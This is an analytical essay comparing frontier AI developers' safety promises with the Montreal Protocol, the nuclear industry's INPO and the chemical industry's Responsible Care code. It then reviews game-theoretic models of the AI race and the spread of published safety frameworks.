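AI developers began promising restraint only a few years ago, so nobody can say yet which of their promises will last. Three older groups made similar promises decades ago: the governments that agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, the companies that run American nuclear plants, and the chemical manufacturers. Members of each group could free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without exercising any themselves. The governments and the nuclear operators penalized free-riding, but the chemical manufacturers did not, and researchers have found little sign that their code reduced pollution.

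### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the usual coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave up CFCs paid the full cost of doing so, while the whole world shared the benefit. If the cost was larger than the country's own share of the benefit, the country lost by giving them up, no matter how many others had done the same.

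The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production and consumption of CFCs and tightened the limits over time. It also banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products that used them, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains. Each country that joined shrank the market outside the treaty, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade ban turned a social dilemma into a coordination game. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) credited much of Montreal's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement, and contrasted it with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had achieved very little.

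A simple example shows how a trade ban could have this effect. Suppose eleven countries trade with one another, and each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side. Giving up CFCs costs a country 3 more than the benefit to its own people. The ban stops treaty members from trading with outsiders. If k of the other ten countries have joined, a country has k trading partners if it joins and 10 − k if it stays out, so its net gain from joining is k − (10 − k) − 3, or 2k − 13.

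| Other countries that have joined (k) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from joining without a trade ban | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Net gain from joining with a trade ban | −13 | −7 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +7 |

Once most countries have joined, the trade ban hurts those that stay out, but before that it hurts those that join first. Montreal's participation threshold dealt with this problem by delaying the treaty until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Until then, a government that had ratified did not have to cut CFCs or stop trading with anyone. In the example, a treaty that takes effect with eight members starts beyond the tipping point. Each member has seven fellow members and gains 1 by staying, while each of the three outsiders would gain 3 by joining.

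Outsiders also had to believe that members would enforce the ban. Members had a reason to, because CFC factories could otherwise have moved abroad and sold their output back to them. Customs officers could also inspect refrigerators and drums of coolant, which helped. Shepherd's *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (2014) notes that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, though the provisions differ a good deal in design and in how governments apply them. Kyoto was much harder to police. Barrett argued that it covered all sectors and greenhouse gases together in order to cut emissions cheaply, and that enforcement then depended on its weakest link.

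Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate whether one country's membership made joining more or less attractive to others. He modeled ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join. The benefit of membership in this model rises over time regardless of who else has joined, so a run of ratifications need not mean that governments are following one another. Heal and Kunreuther, who cite an earlier version of this work, report that each ratification made others more likely.

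This is evidence that the net gain from joining rose with membership. However, Barrett's argument also requires the gain to have started below zero. For some important countries it may have started above zero, which would mean the largest players were never in a dilemma. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, even if no other country adopted them. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap, and large CFC producers such as DuPont were well placed to make them. Such companies may welcome a rule that forces their customers to switch to a newer and more profitable product.

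Both explanations may be right, but about different countries. The United States probably gained from acting whatever others did. India and China had less to gain, and neither joined until members had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, argues that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments and that their ten-year grace period made the agreement less stable. The payments and the trade ban were both in force as membership spread, so we can't tell from universal membership how many countries joined because of the ban. Joining also did not guarantee compliance. In 2019, scientists measuring CFCs in the atmosphere reported signs of new production in eastern China.

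The trade ban grew stronger as adoption spread, which a tipping process requires. But private companies could not have imposed it, because only governments can close a border to trade.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The public and regulatory backlash hurt every American nuclear operator, including those that had done nothing wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares this with the 2011 Fukushima accident, after which Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Such accidents also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in countries as far away as Germany and Switzerland.

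The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to the position of American nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident, when they understood that the worst-run plant in the country could put all of them out of business. Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews and described an appalling state of safety before the accident. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

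This gave them a common interest in safety, but not necessarily a reason for each of them to pay for it. Suppose that a careless operator has a probability p of a serious accident, that a careful one has no accidents, and that a single accident anywhere costs every operator L. Being careful costs c. If m other operators are careless, one operator's care makes a difference only when none of those m has an accident. Its net gain from care is therefore

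p(1 − p)^m L − c.

With 26 operators, p = 10%, L = 100 and c = 5, an operator's net gain from care is about −4.3 if all the others are careless and +5 if they are all careful. It is positive when no more than six others are careless, so this is a coordination game. Heal and Kunreuther's work on tipping grew out of a similar problem in airline security, where an airline's return on its own precautions depends on how many other airlines take them. If the operators share a reputation as before but care costs 15 instead of 5, the net gain is negative however many others are careless. The operators are then in a social dilemma, because each would expect to lose about 94 if all 26 were careless.

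Real nuclear accidents are also much rarer than one in ten. If p is one in a thousand and L is 10,000, one operator's care is worth 10 when all the others are careful and about 9.75 when none of them is. A shared reputation then gives everybody more to lose, but what one operator gains from care hardly depends on what the others do, so getting some operators to take care would do little to tip the rest.

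A 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act had already made nuclear operators financially responsible for one another. If an accident anywhere caused losses above a certain level, they all had to contribute, but only after it happened. Trout notes that they didn't set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

That body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in December 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in its 2011 report, which considered whether the oil industry could copy them. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5.

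Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, most of the rest got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 by name and did not mention the others. This ranking penalized lagging, since a 4 was more embarrassing when nearly everyone else had a 1 or a 2.

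The operators jointly owned a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered damage at their plants and charged less for sites with better INPO grades. It also required policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and nobody had ever left. In a mutual, policyholders pay for one another's losses, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. They also elect the board, which can refuse to cover a reckless member. Trout contrasts this with American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned company that already covered the operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island and did not prevent the accident. He grants that nobody can tell how many accidents there would have been without it.

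The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stood behind both INPO and the insurer. INPO kept its grades confidential, but it told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. From 1984 its inspectors reported such problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy the inspectors. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the National Commission, this case convinced the industry of INPO's power. But INPO's criticism had such force because the plant could not reopen without the NRC's permission.

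The operators' record improved. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president said that the average reactor had gone from about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to about 91%, and from seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. Reactors that rarely shut down also earn more money, so some of the improvement would have been worth making anyway. There is no group of similar operators outside INPO for comparison, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, describe as a common problem in concentrated industries, where nearly all the companies adopt a programme at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has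 also criticized some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

Even so, INPO is the best example among the three of companies policing one another. Its grades and the threat of losing insurance put more pressure on a holdout as other operators improved, and the operators could impose both themselves. The NRC could close a plant regardless of how many others were well run.

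### A chemical industry code without a penalty

The chemical industry's counterpart to the Three Mile Island accident was a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes of conduct, observes that trade associations impose them on members mainly in industries that the public distrusts.

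In 1989 the main American chemical trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the code but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

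King and Lenox used a federal database of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry. About a tenth of the companies took part in Responsible Care, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. They also tended to be better known than other companies and to pollute more than others in their industry.

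The members improved more slowly than the non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that the code had done harm but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. The study did not cover other goals of the code, such as preparing for emergencies.

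Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that this was conclusive, because few companies had joined or left during the period, which made the comparison imprecise, and those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their pollution. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied, such as rules that applied to its other plants. Using data on 2,735 plants up to 2001, they too found that members did not cut pollution relative to similar non-members. In several of their calculations, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members'. In a later version of the study, the estimated increase in pollution intensity was 15.1%.

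A company could therefore benefit from joining Responsible Care even if it gained nothing from following the code. Membership improved its reputation and gave it some protection if something went wrong, regardless of its emissions. King and Lenox concluded that a code like this needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders. They thought INPO had succeeded because the NRC backed it, it had fewer members, and regulation had already reduced competition in its industry.

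The industry adopted part of this advice. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have outside auditors certify them. In 2002, Lenox had still been skeptical of self-regulation but thought that some strategies could solve the problems it had then (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect either.

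Certification may have failed because an auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution programme without finding that it pollutes less. A company that passed also had little to fear from mediocre results. Responsible Care still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so it does not show whether Responsible Care caused the cut.

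Responsible Care relied only on reputation, which companies gained by joining rather than by showing restraint. More members might have made the outsiders more conspicuous, but would not have given members any more reason to stop polluting.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than the nuclear industry had, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. They also share a reputation, at least when it comes to rare disasters. Trout thinks customers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, but a catastrophe caused by one developer could devastate the whole industry. Each developer would bear only part of that loss, so each has a reason to spend too little on preventing it.

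In other ways AI developers are less like the nuclear operators. An AI developer that delays a release might lose customers to a rival, whereas an operator that shut a plant for repairs did not, because utilities did not take one another's customers. INPO could also borrow inspectors from other operators because plants used a small number of well-known designs and operators had few secrets from one another. The National Commission wanted oil companies to lend inspectors in the same way, but warned that this might be harder because their technology varied more and they might worry about revealing it to competitors and about antitrust law. AI developers have the same worries about competitors and antitrust law.

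AI developers also lack an agreed accident record and common measures of safety. INPO could count automatic shutdowns and measure radiation doses, which let executives and insurers compare nuclear plants before a serious accident happened. Trout wrote in 2025 that the AI industry had not yet had a major accident and that its safety standards were still changing. Insurers were selling policies for AI products by then, but these covered only small and medium-sized accidents. The laws on frontier AI are too recent for any agency to have a long record of enforcing them, as the NRC has from licensing, inspecting and closing nuclear plants.

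Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by those developers. He doubts that they would do so voluntarily, because confident founders tend to buy too little insurance. The requirement would apply to each of them regardless of what the others did. The mutual could charge reckless developers more, and because members would pay premiums in advance, they would have a reason to watch one another before an accident.

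This plan has several problems. Trout finds that insurers can price dangers they know about, even with little data, but struggle with those nobody has thought of. Commercial insurers can cover liabilities of up to about $20 billion, far less than a catastrophe could cost, and a developer that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to worry about the rest. Insurers in other industries have sometimes helped their customers hide damaging information instead of reducing the danger. A mutual would also give a handful of competitors power over one another, which they could use to go easy on everyone. And a developer far enough ahead might pay the higher premium, an option Philadelphia Electric did not have once the NRC had shut Peach Bottom.

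## Formal models of the AI race and what makes them dilemmas

The chemical industry's code failed because joining it did not change what a company gained by polluting less. Outsiders cannot observe what a frontier AI developer would gain or lose by restraint, so researchers make assumptions about the race and work out which game follows. Some get a prisoner's dilemma and others a stag hunt, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a developer gains by being first, how likely a disaster is and whom it would hurt, and how soon rivals notice when somebody speeds up.

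### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

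Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), they choose full safety.

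The two hostile teams would each get an average payoff of 0.5 under full safety, but they end up with 0.25. Each team's caution makes the other more cautious, but there is no tipping point beyond which full safety would sustain itself. A team would choose a safety level of about 0.33 against a rival with no safety and about 0.82 against a fully safe one. Because 0.82 is less than 1, the fully safe rival then has a reason to lower its own level, and both teams' safety levels fall to 0.5.

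Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increased the risk of disaster in their model. When the two hostile teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead then knows it has to drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

### A dilemma only at some levels of risk

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divided the race into rounds. A safe developer advances one step per round, while an unsafe one advances s > 1 steps but has a probability p of losing everything it has earned. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers that finish together share it. The researchers then studied a population of virtual developers that tend to copy whoever is earning more per round.

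When the prize is near and much larger than the profits along the way, two safe developers each earn a payoff per round, set here to 1. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each earns s(1 − p), where p is the risk that an unsafe developer loses its payoff. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and earns 2s(1 − p), leaving the safe one with almost nothing. With s = 1.5, the type of game changes at two points as p rises, and safe behavior starts to spread only at a still higher risk.

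| Risk of losing everything (p) | Two-developer game | Behavior that spreads by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both earn more if both are unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone because developers there become unsafe even though they would all earn more if all were safe. Its boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). In the upper part of the zone, from 67% to 78%, a developer that was sure its rival would be safe would want to be safe too. Unsafe behavior still spreads there because it does better on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Credible assurances could therefore be enough to make developers safe in the upper part, but between 33% and 67% someone would have to change the payoffs.

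More competitors make the dilemma harder to escape. With five developers, a single unsafe one takes the whole prize instead of a fifth of it, so a developer gains by abandoning safety until the risk reaches about 87%. Han and colleagues also found that the dilemma zone grows with the number of teams.

Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, this conditional strategy does no better against an unsafe rival than unconditional safety, because the rival still reaches the prize first. In a very long race, profits along the way matter more than the prize, and both kinds of safe developer do well. The problem can also reverse, with developers taking fewer risks than would be best for them as a group. The researchers conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in such cases, but they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff,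 which leaves out anyone else a disaster might harm.

People playing a race of this kind react more to their opponent than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose safe or unsafe moves over at least five rounds. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and tended to make more unsafe moves when they had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons in advance, and the participants had far less at stake than a company does. Still, the results suggest that one reckless competitor can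 set off a race even when the danger is obvious.

### Two countries and one prize

The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published by the research organization RAND, suggests a firmer conclusion than the model supports. In the model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. Their chances of being first are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

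Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates loses 0.2 × 80 = 16 in expected value and avoids none of the danger, so its net gain from restraint, d(0), is −16. If its rival also holds back, it loses the same 16 but avoids c, so d(1) is c − 16. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 16 and a stag hunt if c is more. In general, the threshold for c is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

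Holding back alone is pointless in this model because one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those they would like to relax. If a second accelerating country made a disaster much more likely, a country might gain by holding back regardless of what its rival did.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both countries plan to hold back until one of them accelerates, and then to accelerate forever, and that profits before AGI are the same at either pace. Accelerating first brings a one-round advantage worth 16 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round, but it means both countries eventually lose c. With c = 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if they play it once, but restraint can hold in the repeated version as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each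 round is below 62.5%.

A round in this calculation is the time a country needs to notice its rival's acceleration and respond. If that takes a month, retaliation is a serious threat, but if it takes until the rival has AGI, there is no second round in which to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification essential even where both countries would gain from restraint.

### How much the fear of disaster changes

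*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should already see the race as a stag hunt. It responds to two writers who thought an agreement to stop would not hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the reward for breaking out of one would be too great, and Hunter Ash wrote that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was well over 50%.

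In the post's model, each side can build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q and gives both sides −D. A side that builds while the other pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. If q is greater than W/(W + D), this is negative, so pausing is the better reply to a pause. Building is still the better reply to building, so the game is then a stag hunt. The threshold for q is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W and 1% if D is 99 times W.

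When the risk of doom, q, is just above the threshold, a side should pause only if it is nearly certain that the other will. For example, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side should be at least 90% sure when q is 11%, but only 44% sure when q is 20%. The post accepts that verification and assurance would be the hard part. Its claim that an agreement is feasible means only that neither side would want to break it if it were certain that the other would keep it.

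As in the RAND model, only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds no danger. The post's author noted in a reply to a reader that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause doom. If each AI carries the same independent risk, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good, a side does better by pausing when that risk is above about 11%, even if the other side builds. Most of the range of risks that made the game a stag hunt then disappears, and fear of disaster alone is enough to stop both sides.

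*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes the best case on the other side. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone can see the fish becoming scarcer and the same fleets meet year after year, so restraint comes to look better than another season of overfishing. In an AGI race, the prize does not shrink, developers cannot easily see how far ahead or how careless their rivals are, and there may be only one round. The essay also notes that a leader who believes winning would bring permanent security will race for it even if that belief is false.

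Even in the essay's account, the game moves toward a stag hunt if racers expect to lose control of what they build. So the two sides agree on most of the logic and disagree about what the people in charge believe. According to the forum post, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. At 10%, the race is a stag hunt for them only if they think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter doubted that leaders see it that way, because a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging may think winning would save his own life.

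### Racing and pacing when rivals can respond

In most of these models, developers choose a course and then wait to see who wins. Real companies can change speed at any time and watch one another. After several AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built both features into a model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

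At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total progress it has made. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and it may become more likely as that firm gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, so that capabilities stay level with safety.

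A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profit grows at rate α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, which the firms must weigh against the chance of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that chance as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which endless racing, starting level with safety, would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing rate.

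Their first theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but a strategy of racing in every situation is not. The second cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. That firm suffers from its rival's progress whatever it does, so it gives up (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to speed g.

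In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing together from a level start is worth 0.400 to each firm, in units of its initial rate of profit.

If the effective hazard is 0.4, racing together is worth 0.417 to each firm, so both prefer to race. Either firm can also guarantee itself at least that much by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise or threat between them can make permanent pacing stable. In such a reckless industry, failing to cooperate harms the public but not the firms, even though the situation might look like a social dilemma from outside. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took some of society's losses into account. Liability law or compulsory insurance could make them do that, but an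 agreement among the firms would not, because they do not want to slow down.

At a hazard of 0.9, racing together gives each firm only 0.345. Both would rather pace together, but mutual racing and mutual pacing can both be equilibria, which makes the game a stag hunt. In the paper's example, one firm has a capability of 0.20, level with safety, and its rival is at 0.10. Suppose the leader slows to speed g until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along, so it does better not to slow down alone.

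The leader loses a lot by refusing if its rival would have cooperated. By the same calculation, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of this is more than about 17%. This holds only because the lead is small, at 0.1. With a lead of 0.5, slowing down at once would bring the leader only about 0.337 even with a cooperative rival, because catching up would take five times as long. Pacing is therefore easier to start when firms are nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues found a narrow lead dangerous because the teams in their model could not slow down together after seeing what each other did.

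Above the second cutoff, a leader that is level with safety gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing in every situation is no longer a stable strategy. But when two firms are racing side by side, one that slows down alone loses ground without making anybody safer, because the other's model is just as dangerous. A leader already far ahead of safety may also keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime.

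Anything that moves the cutoffs can change the game. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, speeding up safety work from g = 0.5 to g = 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8. This moves the firms from the stag hunt to the region where a leader would slow down unprompted. Customers could have a similar effect by paying less for extra capability. If α fell from 2 to 1.7 with g still at 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.35 and 0.85. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities.

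### How hidden progress creates a dilemma

Pacing at a hazard of 0.9 depends on each firm expecting the other to respond if it speeds up. Suppose instead that each firm makes one permanent choice between racing and pacing, that capabilities start level with safety, and that the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead. The paper's profit formula then gives the following payoffs.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Racing while the rival paces | Pacing while the rival races | Game if neither can respond |
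|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.294 | Both prefer racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

At 0.9, a firm that races gets 0.417 if its rival never responds and 0.345 if its rival responds at once, compared with 0.400 for pacing. With profits and danger unchanged, the firms are therefore in a stag hunt if they can see each other's progress and in a prisoner's dilemma if they cannot.

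AI companies have models that they have not yet released, so real developers are somewhere between these extremes. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between the development of a model and its deployment, and assume that a rival learns of the model only when it is deployed. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time (the units are arbitrary and cannot be converted into months). With a longer lag, pacing fails even though both firms would still be better off with it. At a hazard of 1.2 the firms can sustain pacing with any lag, and at 0.4 they cannot sustain it however short the lag is.

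Firms in the middle region would therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the testing organization METR, inside each firm. The evaluator would not have to punish anyone, only tell each firm soon enough that the other had sped up. The case for an evaluator may be stronger than their formal model implies, because they assume that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A firm that used its hidden AI model to speed up its research could build a larger lead during the same lag.

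Transparency can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever. Faster detection then means that a firm loses less by waiting to see its rival stop, and if both wait, neither stops. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, and a further improvement can restore it. Evaluators who report after a long delay might not help much, and could make each company more inclined to wait for the other to stop first.

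### What the models leave out

Most of these results are for two competitors, but the AI frontier has more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so if a third firm refused to slow down, the other two could not keep the frontier level with safety by slowing down themselves. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts effort toward speed and raises the risk of doom. In large enough markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

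In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot influence safety, which advances at the same rate whether they race or pause. If companies used a pause to move researchers into safety work, safety would advance faster, and pausing would be more attractive than it is in the model. If safety researchers need the newest AI models to make progress, a pause might slow their work instead. The model also leaves out governments that could fine a firm for racing and staff who might quit because of it.

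Fudenberg and Koh's model also doesn't include a rival state alongside the two firms. They think their results might apply to the United States and China as the two players, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models those two countries. But American companies face each other and China at the same time. Two of them might be in a stag hunt with each other and still keep racing because they expect a Chinese developer to race, and they may find that developer much harder to observe than each other.

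Finally, these models usually assign both sides the same estimate of the risk. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good in the forum post's model. One company puts the risk at 20% and would pause if it were sure that its rival would. Its rival puts the risk at 5% and expects to gain half the value of winning by building while the first company pauses. The rival will therefore build regardless of what the first company does, and the first company will build too if it knows this. Inspections would only confirm what each already expects. A pause would require convincing the rival that the risk is above 10% or making building less profitable for it.

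## Published safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) thinks one developer can change what the others gain from restraint, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and relies on "market-like forces" to get its rivals to adopt them too. His main example is recruiting, and he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate these forces because they are decentralized, like Adam Smith's invisible hand.

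This strategy works only if a practice that first earns Anthropic a reward for standing out later earns every other company a penalty for lagging, and if that penalty outweighs the burden of adopting the practice. Amodei admits that the strategy has a built-in tension, because the leading company can do the most to raise others' standards, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more critical, arguing that Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward the top, which is a poor bargain if Anthropic's own standards are too low.

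Anthropic hoped to start such a race with its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a February post about the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted other companies to introduce similar ones, which might become voluntary standards or influence laws. Frameworks are a useful test of the idea because they are public and dated, and a single framework can contain both promises that demand little of the developer and promises that demand a great deal.

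### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model gained a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

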